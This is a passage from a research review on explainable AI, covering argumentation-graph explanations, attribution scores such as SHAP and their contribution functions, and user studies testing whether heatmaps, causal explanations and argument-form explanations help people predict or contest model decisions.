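The paper's opening example has the same weakness. The claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument with strength 0.85 and an attacking argument with strength 0.70, and its final strength is 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.71 to reach that value. With a neutral start of 0.5, it would have ended at 0.575, so a user who reads the two arguments as the reason for the 0.75 would be mostly wrong.

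*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) avoids this problem by always starting the claim at 0.5 and adds "uncertain" as a third verdict. Other systems take arguments from more than one source. *MArgE* (2025) combines argument trees from several language models, and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) builds graphs from debates with several speakers.

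An advantage of these graphs is that users can dispute a verdict at a particular point. In one example, Mixtral's arguments led to the wrong verdict "false". A user noticed faulty reasoning in the attacking argument and lowered its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and strengthening one on the other side never raises it. Telling a chatbot to reconsider offers no such guarantee. However, the proof doesn't rule out corrections that have no effect, and a mistaken correction can change the verdict as easily as a justified one.

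### What the graph leaves unexplained

The graph shows exactly how the formula computes the verdict from the arguments and their starting strengths, but not why the language models wrote those arguments or chose those strengths. Freedman and colleagues criticise step-by-step reasoning because the steps a model writes down may not be the process that produced its answer. The same doubt applies to the arguments in their own system. A model could favour an answer because of a familiar phrase in the question, then write a plausible argument about evidence that played no part in its choice.

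The starting strengths depend heavily on the orchestrator's instructions, and different instructions would sometimes change the winner. Jin and colleagues found that language models often gave ratings of 0.8 or more regardless of an argument's quality, so they told the orchestrator to treat 0.5 as normal and keep most ratings between 0.3 and 0.7. The ratings still contain some useful information, since setting them all to 0.5 lowered ARGORA's accuracy on all seven tests, by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

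Cutting an attack from the graph also differs from removing it from the discussion. Suppose cutting an expert's attack would raise an answer from 0.6 to 0.8. If the expert had never made the attack, the answer might not have reached 0.8, because another expert might have raised the same objection. The cut leaves every other argument as it is, much as changing the income on a loan application leaves the applicant's savings unchanged. To find out what would have happened, one would have to rerun the discussion without the attack, probably several times.

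Jin and colleagues don't claim that the winning answer is true. If all the experts share a false belief, no one attacks it, and the graph will show a well-supported answer.

### Scores for arguments

A discussion can produce more arguments than people want to read, so researchers have developed ways to score how much each argument contributes to the verdict. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares four of them. Its example has three arguments, each with a starting strength of 0.5. For a loan, these could be the claim "the applicant will repay", an attacker, "the applicant missed payments", and a supporter of that attacker, "a credit agency reports late payments". The DF-QuAD method raises the attacker's strength to 0.75, which lowers the claim's strength to 0.125.

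| Score | Missed payments | Agency report |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Removal without help from others | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The removal score is the claim's final strength with an argument minus its final strength without it. In a tree, this equals the effect of an ARGORA cut. The second score is calculated the same way, but only after deleting the argument's own supporters and attackers, so the score for the missed payments excludes the strength they gained from the agency report. The Shapley value treats arguments as SHAP treats features, adding them to the graph in every possible order. The gradient is the rate at which the claim's final strength changes with an argument's starting strength.

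All four sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The missed payments matter three times as much as the report by the removal score, but the two matter equally by the gradient. Only the Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the total change in the claim, here −0.375. As with features, though, they don't show what removing one argument would do. For example, the two supporters at 0.9 have Shapley values of about 0.25 each, but their removal scores are only 0.045 each.

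An argument's removal score and gradient can even have opposite signs. Suppose an argument with strength 0.7 supports three others, one of which supports a claim while the other two attack it. These three start at 0 and the claim starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.395. Deleting the first argument would raise the claim to 0.5, so its removal score is negative. But strengthening it slightly would also raise the claim, so its gradient is positive. Kampik and colleagues use a graph like this to show that no score can always have the right sign for both deletion and slight strengthening. This conflict cannot arise under DF-QuAD in the trees of Freedman and colleagues and of ARGORA, because each argument affects the claim by only one route.

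Users of SHAP face largely the same choices, except that SHAP has to fill in values for a missing feature, while an argument can simply be deleted from the graph. The Shapley values of arguments therefore avoid the dispute over marginal and conditional averages, but someone still has to decide whether an argument deserves credit for the help it receives.

*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends the scores from single arguments to sets, which is useful when arguments overlap. Removing the two supporters at 0.9 together gives a score of 0.495, which shows a dependence that removing each one alone does not.

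### Why one conclusion rather than another

The scores above explain the strength of one claim, but people usually want to know why one outcome occurred rather than another. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) therefore score each argument for its effect on the difference in strength between two claims. In their example, a program classifies an animal that has stripes and eats plants. Both features support "zebra". Eating plants also supports "horse", but stripes attack it. If all arguments and claims start with a strength of 0.5, "zebra" ends at 0.875 and "horse" at 0.5.

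Removing either feature would lower "zebra" by 0.125, so the two are equally good reasons by their removal scores. For "horse", the removal scores are −0.25 for stripes and 0.25 for eating plants. Subtracting these from the scores for "zebra" gives 0.375 for stripes and −0.125 for eating plants, so the stripes are the reason for "zebra" rather than "horse". Yin and colleagues prove that subtraction is the only way to combine the two sets of scores that meets a few reasonable conditions. One condition is that the score for zebra over horse plus the score for horse over tiger equals the score for zebra over tiger.

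The contrast can also expose a bias. Yin and colleagues took data on defendants in the United States and changed many of the labels so that Black defendants appeared at higher risk of reoffending. They trained a small neural network on these data and represented it as an argument graph. For one Black defendant, the network predicted medium risk, but it would have predicted low risk for a white defendant with the same record. Race had the smallest effect of the eight features in the gradient scores for "medium", at −0.0175. It had the largest effect in the scores for "medium rather than low", at 0.2764. Over 141 such defendants, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 in the first kind of score to 2.62 in the second.

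The test favoured the method, because Yin and colleagues selected defendants for whom changing race alone would change the prediction. The improvement also comes more from contrasting the two risk classes than from the argument graph, because the same subtraction works on ordinary attribution scores for those classes. The graph's contribution is clearer in their medical example, where a positive virus test favours antiviral drugs over antibiotics. A score shows how strongly the test favours antivirals, and the graph shows that it does so by making viral pneumonia more likely and bacterial pneumonia less likely.

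## Experiments on how people use attribution scores and causal explanations

People may learn nothing about a model from an explanation that matches it exactly. To find out whether they learn from an explanation, researchers have to test it on them, and the result depends a good deal on what they measure.

### What the experiments measure

Experiments usually test understanding with forward simulation, in which people see explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs. Someone who has learned that the first bank refuses only applicants with both a low income and missed payments should be able to predict its decision on a new applicant.

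Whether participants can still see an explanation while they predict a model's output affects what an experiment measures. SHAP scores and the base value add up to the output, so participants who see them can work out the answer by reading the chart, without knowing the model's rule. Testing what they have learned about the model requires hiding the scores.

Other experiments measure decision quality, meaning how well people do a task of their own with an AI's help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which incorrect explanations made participants less accurate at identifying birds, especially if they were not experts. Such a result may have little to do with understanding, because simply relying on the AI more or less also changes how well people do. People's own knowledge can also affect the results. In some image tasks, participants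 did well despite badly placed heatmaps, probably because they could recognise the picture themselves.

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people how satisfied they are, how much they trust the system and whether they understand it. Their answers would be enough if people who felt they understood a model could also predict its output.

### Partly wrong heatmaps

Baer and colleagues tested both that assumption and the value of fidelity. They asked 200 people online to predict how an AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) of 30 points added somewhere along it. The random walk also had peaks and valleys, so participants could hardly find the added one by eye. A heatmap in the style of feature attribution highlighted it.

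The researchers set the classification rule themselves instead of training a model, so they knew the right explanation of every curve and could make it less accurate by a set amount. Depending on the group, the highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, and any remainder fell on the adjacent stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then classified 20 more with the heatmap but without feedback. Unlike a set of SHAP scores, the heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley.

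| True region highlighted | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A heatmap that missed 30% of its target helped participants little beyond guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. Participants did significantly worse with heatmaps that covered 70% of the target than with those that covered 100% or 85%. There was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none.

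With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants classified at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule, nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some people may therefore have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of what the AI did, or without being able to put it into words. Even with a rule this simple, perfectly faithful heatmaps were clearly not enough for everybody.

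These percentages aren't comparable to the failure rates that Albini and colleagues found for SHAP and LIME. A highlight in slightly the wrong place is a different kind of error from a wrong sign or a missing intermediate step, and nobody knows how badly either of those last two affects a reader.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 70% group, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and in the 55% group 37% did, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps. Answers to the five rating questions correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24, averaged over the groups). The correlation with accuracy was somewhat stronger when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but this came mainly from participants who predicted well. Among participants who had learned nothing, ratings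 were almost unrelated to performance. Developers who choose between explanation methods by asking users which one they like could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

### Adding up the bars

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use attribution scores. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while using five features to predict an AI's classifications, such as whether it would classify a wine as high or low quality. The students saw signed attribution scores as coloured bars in some sessions, "importance" scores in others, and no scores in the rest. Importance scores replace every negative score with zero, so they don't show which way a feature pushed the prediction.

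With signed scores, all the students ended up adding the bars, often looking only at the longest. With importance scores, some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the most important features. Others guessed the missing signs and then added the bars. A few ignored the wine's actual values and looked for patterns in the bars, such as the wine being type 1 whenever acidity matters more than alcohol. Some found the bars confusing and stopped using them.

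The main experiment had 335 online participants and three datasets, on income, forest cover and wine. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. In each of two sessions they practised on 10 cases with feedback, then predicted 18 cases with the scores on screen and 18 without.

| Shown in practice | Shown in the test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
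| importance scores | nothing | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| importance scores | importance scores | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| signed scores | nothing | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| signed scores | signed scores | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |

On all three datasets, people who could see signed scores predicted significantly better than people who never saw an explanation. On the forest data, the same participants' accuracy was 94.7% with the scores but 56.6% without them, no better than that of the group that never had any. They could read the chart very well but had learned almost nothing about the model from it.

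Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who practised with either kind of score kept a significant advantage after the scores were removed. Their tables support this only for importance scores on the wine data. The 11-point gain from signed scores on the income data is large enough to take seriously, but it wasn't significant. Each session also had only ten practice cases, and people who work with a model for months might learn more.

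The researchers then fitted a simple model of memory and attention to each participant's answers to infer which method the person was using. When signed scores disappeared from the screen, 32% to 65% of sessions, depending on the dataset, still fitted the adding-up method, now done from memory. The rest fitted a method that uses only the feature values. When importance scores were visible, 22% to 35% of sessions fitted a method that ignores them. The general public would probably do worse, because another 165 people were excluded after failing a comprehension check, which included questions as basic as which two features had the longest bars.

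Adding up the bars of an additive explanation recovers the output, but it gives wrong answers when someone uses it to predict a change. Our refused applicant might reason that without the −0.3 for low income, the output would be the base value of 0.9 minus 0.6, or 0.3. With a high income, the output would actually be 1 at the first bank and 0.6 at the second.

### Scores mistaken for advice

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found people making a cruder version of this mistake. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One applicant, Alex, had a score of 31. The participants saw three explanations of it in turn:

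- a SHAP chart;
- a counterfactual explanation, which lists the smallest changes that would lead to a better score;
- a set of curves showing how Alex's score would respond if one feature changed and the others stayed fixed (individual conditional expectation, or ICE).

For each explanation, participants had to say which features mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. A SHAP chart answers only the first two questions, and all nine participants answered those correctly. But four also used the sign and size of a feature's score to predict what would happen if the feature changed, and three took the signs as advice on what Alex should do. One reasoned that three features had negative scores, so their values must be low and Alex needed to raise them. Applied to the applicant whose missed payments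 score −0.6, this reasoning would wrongly imply that missing more payments would help.

Participants made the opposite mistake with explanations about changes. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important ones for the original score, which doesn't follow. All nine tried to rank the features by the shape of the ICE curves. When the researchers put all three explanations on one screen, the explanations together answered every question, but participants tended to stay with a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. So people over-read other kinds of explanation as well as attribution scores, and adding a second kind doesn't prevent it.

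An online experiment with 316 people tested whether they could recognise when an explanation doesn't answer a question. Participants studied either SHAP charts or ICE curves and then answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". With a SHAP chart and a short note on its meaning, people got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. With ICE curves, they recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable questions. These questions covered several kinds of unsupported conclusion, including conclusions about all applicants from one applicant's chart, so the figures don't measure how often people take a score's sign as advice.

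Other groups could first question a chatbot about the explanation. If the explanation couldn't answer a question, one version of the chatbot said why, and recognition of unanswerable SHAP questions rose to 49.7%. A second version also supplied another explanation that contained the answer, and recognition rose to 65.7%. Participants also did better on the answerable questions, at about 80%, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. The chatbot groups spent around 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

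Xuan and colleagues also asked for ratings. People who had used the first version of the chatbot rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people who had received no help did, even though the chart was the same and the chatbot users understood its limits better. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such ratings.

More than three quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation they were shown. For SHAP charts, the most common of these questions was what the applicant could change. This is a causal question, and people's interest in it is a good reason to try explanations that address it, but not evidence that people would understand them.

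### What lawyers made of SHAP

An applicant may also want to dispute the decision. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can contest certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and many legal scholars think this right requires that they be given some explanation of the decision. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked GDPR experts to judge explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

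All nine experts judged a global SHAP chart, which averages the scores over many applicants. Most found it unclear and unsuitable for contesting a refusal. One couldn't see how to use it to build a coherent argument that an applicant was creditworthy.

Eight of the experts also judged a SHAP chart for the individual applicant, and their views were more mixed. They split about evenly on whether it was clear and whether it would let the applicant contest the decision. A small majority thought it gave too little information about the reasons for the decision, and most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Six experts saw counterfactual examples, and a small majority of their answers rated these as suitable for contesting a decision, though not for checking its lawfulness. One expert pointed out that such examples could please a customer by showing how to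 qualify next time but would not help assess the risk of discrimination.

With so few experts, the small majorities are weak evidence. State and colleagues also collected opinions and did not test whether anyone could use these explanations to contest a decision. The format may have influenced the answers too, since SHAP's output was shown as a plot and the counterfactuals as a table, and some experts said they would have preferred plain text. Format less easily explains the more general complaint, because a lawyer challenging a refusal needs the bank's grounds in a form that one can accept or reject, which a bar of length 0.3 does not provide.

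### Causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent

None of the experiments described so far varied causal structure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test of it, in an experiment that applies some of the recommendations from Miller's review.

The system to be explained was an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an army and destroy the enemy's. The agent had learned through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving rewards. It played a simplified version of the game with four actions, such as building barracks or supply depots, and nine variables describing the state of play.

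The researchers drew a causal graph of these variables by hand and attached an action to each arrow. One chain runs from the number of supply depots to the number of the agent's own units, then to destroyed enemy units and buildings. A program then learned the equations from records of play. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the goal and keeps only the first and last steps of the chain to keep the explanation short. To explain why the agent didn't do something else, it compares the chain for the action taken with the chain for the alternative and reports the difference. When asked why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, it outputs, in effect, that more depots are desirable at this point because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

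The experiment had 120 participants, recruited online and divided equally among four conditions:

- no explanation, only video of the game;
- relevant variables, with statements that an action is likely to increase a certain variable;
- causal explanations, with the matching part of the causal graph;
- detailed causal explanations, whose graph also included the small individual actions.

Participants watched five clips and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then saw eight new clips without explanations and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction 0, for a maximum of 16.

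| Explanation | Mean score | p-value against none | p-value against relevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.53 | – | – |
| relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 | – |
| causal | 10.90 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 | 0.316 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the first two groups had learned very little. The causal group did significantly better than both. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, the causal group predicted about 5.5 of the 8 clips correctly, compared with 4.5 for the relevant variables group, and the differences remain significant. One more correct prediction in eight is a modest gain, but it came after five short clips and with no explanation in view, which makes it more impressive than the 94.7% on the forest data.

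The causal group rated its explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variables group rated its own, but not as significantly easier to understand. None of the four trust ratings differed significantly. The detailed version did not do significantly better than either baseline.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from causal structure, because the conditions differ in other ways. A statement about a relevant variable mentions one effect of an action. The causal explanation also mentions the goal, and it can contrast the action with an alternative, which people find useful in any explanation. It is also longer and worded differently. Extra information alone probably didn't produce the gain, because the detailed version contained more than the ordinary causal version and scored slightly lower. A group that learned the goal without the chain leading to it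 would have been needed to separate the effect of the causal chain from that of the goal.

The comparison also wasn't with attribution scores. Relevant variables come without numbers, so the result can't show that causal explanations beat SHAP.

The graph describes how actions affect the game but leaves out the agent's own calculations. Using it to explain the agent's actions requires assuming that the agent pursues the goals in the graph. This worked well for StarCraft II, where Madumal and colleagues predicted the agent's next action from the learned equations with up to 94.7% accuracy. In a simulated walking task, accuracy was about 57%, so explanations built on those equations could easily have misled people about what the agent would do.

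### Later tests

This is an early result about one game-playing agent, and it still lacks a proper replication. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a second StarCraft II study, in which 30 people saw no explanation, explanations based on states and actions, or the same kind of causal explanation. They also predicted the agent's next action, but this task was only meant to get them thinking about its behaviour. The study was designed to collect the 240 explanations they then wrote themselves, so it does not check the earlier scores.

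*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) reports the closest later test. It used MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game, and estimated the causal graph from recorded games instead of drawing it by hand. For any moment in a game, the program shows which unit counts affect which others, with a number on each arrow. In one example, more blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units, which reduce the number of the opponent's heavy units.

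Eight longtime strategy-game players looked at a moment in a game and predicted what would happen a few steps later. Each answered different questions with and without the causal graph. They got 8 of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 of 8 without it.

The totals suggest that each person answered one question in each condition. If so, four people were right both times and four were right only with the graph. If the graph made no difference, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four differences favoured it. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the evidence exploratory.

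It is also unclear what the graph was compared with. The main text says that participants in the control condition could look at SHAP values, but an appendix describes that condition without them. Control participants could also scroll back through earlier moments of the game, which participants with the graph could not. The graph shows how the numbers of units influence each other, which is very close to what participants were asked, whereas a SHAP value shows only how much a feature contributed to an output. The result may therefore be due more to the relevance of the information than to its causal form.

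One of the experts was puzzled by two arrows, each showing that more of one unit meant fewer of another. After the experimenter stepped in, the expert understood that the arrows showed a trade-off in production and not a contradiction, but a bank's customer would have no experimenter to ask.

A test of causal structure alone would change only the arrows and keep the features, the numbers and the length of the explanation the same. The two banks would suit this test because they give a refused applicant identical scores. One group could see the scores alone, a second could also see the arrow showing that a high income cancels missed payments, and a third could see an extra arrow in the wrong place. All three would then predict the first bank's decision on an applicant with a high income and missed payments. If the second group predicted most accurately, the difference would be due to the arrow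 it saw.

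## Experiments on explanations given as arguments

Nobody seems to have run that test. Most experiments on argument-form explanations test simpler things, such as whether people can read the arrows in an argument graph, and only a few compare these graphs directly with attribution scores. Others present the arguments as sentences, or show people the evidence for and against every possible answer.

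### How people read a supporting arrow

A DARX contains a supporting arrow only if every other value would make the prediction less probable. This strict rule is useful only if readers expect such an arrow to raise the probability, and Albini and colleagues tested whether they do in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*. They recruited 72 people online and kept the 40 who passed attention checks for misreading basic information on the screen or rushing through the questions.

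Each participant answered six questions about a classifier that recommends a control mode from features such as wind strength, sky condition and altimeter error. In one question, the graph came with a probability of 0.979 for "automatic". Participants had to predict whether this probability would increase, decrease or stay the same if the graph gained a green arrow with a plus sign from the size of the altimeter error. They could also answer that they didn't know. Other questions added a red arrow with a minus sign.

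Most answers matched the intended reading, in which positive arrows raise the probability and negative arrows lower it. Random answers would be very unlikely to produce this result (p well below 0.001). Participants who answered their six questions consistently were more likely to read the arrows as intended.

So an arrow that fails the dialectical test will probably mislead people. But the experiment had no group that saw LIME or SHAP, and a green bar with a plus sign would probably create the same expectation. The result is therefore a reason to make the signs reliable in any explanation, but it doesn't show that graphs work better than scores. The colours and signs also nearly gave the answer away, so participants only needed to understand the notation, not the classifier. Because the classifier was a naive Bayes model, every arrow pointed directly at the prediction, so the experiment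 didn't test whether people can follow a chain of arrows, which is the main thing a graph adds to a list of scores.

### Argument graphs against attribution scores

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) tested graphs with a middle layer as explanations of a neural network that sorts news articles into four topics. The middle layer consists of the network's filters, which are units that respond to particular kinds of phrase. Words support or attack filters, which in turn support or attack the predicted topic. One graph had 73 arguments, so users see only the strongest supporters and attackers. Each filter appears as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most, and clicking on the cloud shows which words in the article support or attack that filter.

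The 72 participants could read these clouds well. Shown a single cloud, they chose a topic that the filter strongly supported in over 97% of answers. When asked which of four phrases best matched a cloud, they were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Shown only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, without the article, they named the right topic in over 80% of cases.

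The last result resembles forward simulation, but people could have succeeded without learning much about the network, because a cloud of business phrases suggests "business" to anyone who reads the news. The researchers also used only articles that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence.

Participants saw the graph next to a LIME or SHAP explanation of the same prediction and rated both. They thought the graph gave more insight into the network than LIME (p < 0.004) or SHAP (p < 0.006). It also inspired more trust than SHAP (p < 0.002), but not significantly more than LIME (p = 0.32). However, Baer and colleagues found that ratings can be almost unrelated to what people have learned. People may find a display of a network's inner units insightful even if they can't use it to predict anything.

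Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, compared graphs and scores by how well people performed a task. Their classifier adds up weights for patterns in a text. Take the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", which the classifier rates as positive:

| Pattern | Weight |
|---|---|
| a positive word ("better") | +1.2 |
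| "hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "nothing" followed by a positive word | −0.9 |
| constant | −0.1 |

The total is 0.3, which the classifier converts into a probability of 0.57. A plain list of weights puts "better" first, although the classifier largely discounts a positive word that follows "nothing". The argument graph links the overlapping patterns. In one version, the two general patterns ("nothing" and a positive word) feed into the specific pattern that combines them. Together the three patterns contribute −0.1, which leaves "hot sausages" at +0.5 as the main reason for the positive rating. The total is still 0.3, so the graph matches the classifier as exactly as the list does, and it also shows which reasons cancel out.

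The researchers then tested whether such graphs help people recognise fake hotel reviews, which is hard for humans. They divided 100 participants equally among four kinds of explanation. Two were flat lists, one from this classifier and one from a support vector machine (SVM), another simple model that weights individual words. The other two were graphs, one showing only the top level and one with arguments that participants could expand to see the supports and attacks beneath them. Participants judged ten reviews, studied ten others with explanations, and then judged the original ten twice more, first unaided and then with explanations but without the AI's prediction.

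| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After, without help | After, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| word list (SVM) | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 |
| pattern list | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 |
| graph, top level only | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 |
| graph, expandable | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 |

The scores are out of 10. Studying the explanations did not help participants judge reviews unaided, but all four groups did better with explanations on the screen. The groups did not differ significantly. This makes a large advantage for graphs over lists unlikely on this task, but with 25 people in each group and widely varying scores, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than one review in ten.

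Interaction also had no clear benefit. Participants with the expandable graph scored only 0.2 higher than those with the fixed one, and none of them mentioned the hidden arguments when describing how they had spotted fake reviews. One participant with the word list got at least 8 out of 10 by checking whether a review had more red or green highlighting. This method recovers the AI's prediction from the colours, much as the students in *CoAX* recovered it by adding up the bars.

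No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare argument graphs directly with attribution scores, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. In the direct comparisons so far, people rated graphs as more insightful than scores in one study and performed about equally well with either in another.

### Physicians and three kinds of sentence

Most users would probably rather read a sentence than a graph. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians from two hospitals to judge such sentences. The ten cases were real patients who had briefly lost consciousness, from an epileptic seizure, a syncope (fainting) or a psychogenic seizure, which has psychological causes. A Bayesian network with 36 features served as the AI. The researchers turned its predictions into sentences with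 three templates:

- The attribution template names two features that support the diagnosis. For example, the patient very likely has syncope because the episodes occur only while standing or walking and lying down can relieve the symptoms.
- The counterfactual template describes what would have led to each of the other two diagnoses. For example, a psychogenic seizure would have been most likely if the episodes had had clear triggers and had fluctuated significantly.
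- The exclusion template gives reasons for ruling out each of the other two diagnoses. For example, an epileptic seizure is unlikely because there were no clear triggers and the EEG showed no signs specific to epilepsy.

The features in the first template came from LIME, and those in the second came from a standard counterfactual method. The physicians rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how comprehensible, plausible and complete it was, and on whether they would use a similar one with a colleague.

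The physicians rated the attribution sentences best overall, with the clearest lead in comprehensibility and plausibility. All three kinds of explanation had median ratings above 3 for comprehensibility. Ratings for completeness were lower, and most of the physicians would not have used any of the three to explain a case to a colleague.

All three templates produce arguments, and participants saw no bar charts or graphs, so the result doesn't show that attribution is better than argument. The attribution template also had two advantages. It needs only one sentence with two features, while the others need two sentences with two features each. And when medical experts didn't consider LIME's top features relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less important features that the experts did consider relevant. This would have made the sentences more plausible but less accurate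 about what the network relied on.

Before seeing the AI's sentences, the physicians wrote their own explanations, in which they often ruled out other diagnoses, yet they later gave the exclusion template low ratings. So they may have disliked the particular sentences more than the form of argument. Liedeker and colleagues point out that no single symptom's presence or absence can reliably settle the diagnosis, so "ruled out" may have sounded too strong after only two features. In their own explanations, the physicians most often called the case typical of a diagnosis, which none of the templates did.

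In interviews, the physicians said they had not been told how reliable the explanations were or how certain the predictions were. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for every case, and suggested more detail for complex cases and for less experienced doctors. Some wanted statistics or graphics, while others worried about information overload.

The study can't show whether the sentences improve diagnoses, because the physicians were already experienced and all eight agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. With so few participants, the ratings are mainly useful for ideas on improving the explanations.

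### Verbal attributions tested on a language model

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations help predict a model's answers, rather than collecting opinions of the explanations. The predictor was a language model, GPT-5-mini, rather than a person. The study explained three small language models that answer questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini saw the passage, a question and the small model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

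For some explanations, an attribution method found the parts of the passage that most affected the answer, and these were put into words using a fixed template. Other explanations were rationales that the smaller models wrote themselves. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of predictions that were exactly correct.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
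| most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| most important sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Neither attributions nor rationales were better in general. A key sentence helped much more than a rationale written after the answer, but less than step-by-step reasoning. A key word chosen by the same attribution method as the key sentence was useless, and more fluent wording didn't help either. For designers of argument-form explanations, the most useful finding is that the amount of context in each reason can matter more than the method that selected it.

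The gains from step-by-step reasoning come partly from information about the passage rather than about the model. When GPT-5-mini received Llama's reasoning but had to predict the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when predicting Llama's own. Reasoning about a passage can include facts that help answer the next question, whichever model is answering. Hong and Roth got a similar overall ranking with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, but they leave open how closely a language model's predictions match those of people. People might tire of a long chain of reasoning that GPT-5-mini can process easily.

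### Evidence for and against every option

The explanations so far start from the AI's answer. Miller has since proposed an alternative, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An evaluative AI system need not recommend anything. It helps people narrow down the options and gives them the evidence for and against any they ask about. A doctor who suspects influenza could ask for the evidence for and against it without first hearing that the AI favours pneumonia.

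Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The evidence consisted of a score $W$ for each feature and each price range:

$$W = \log \frac{P(\text{feature value, if the house is in this price range})}{P(\text{feature value, if it is in another price range})}.$$

This "weight of evidence" is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It is positive if the feature is more common among houses in that price range than among other houses. The psychological report in the criminal case had a likelihood ratio of 6, so its weight of evidence would be ln 6, or about 1.8. The evidence is therefore a kind of feature score, and the experiment tested a way of presenting such scores rather than an alternative to them.

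One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation. A third group saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
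| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

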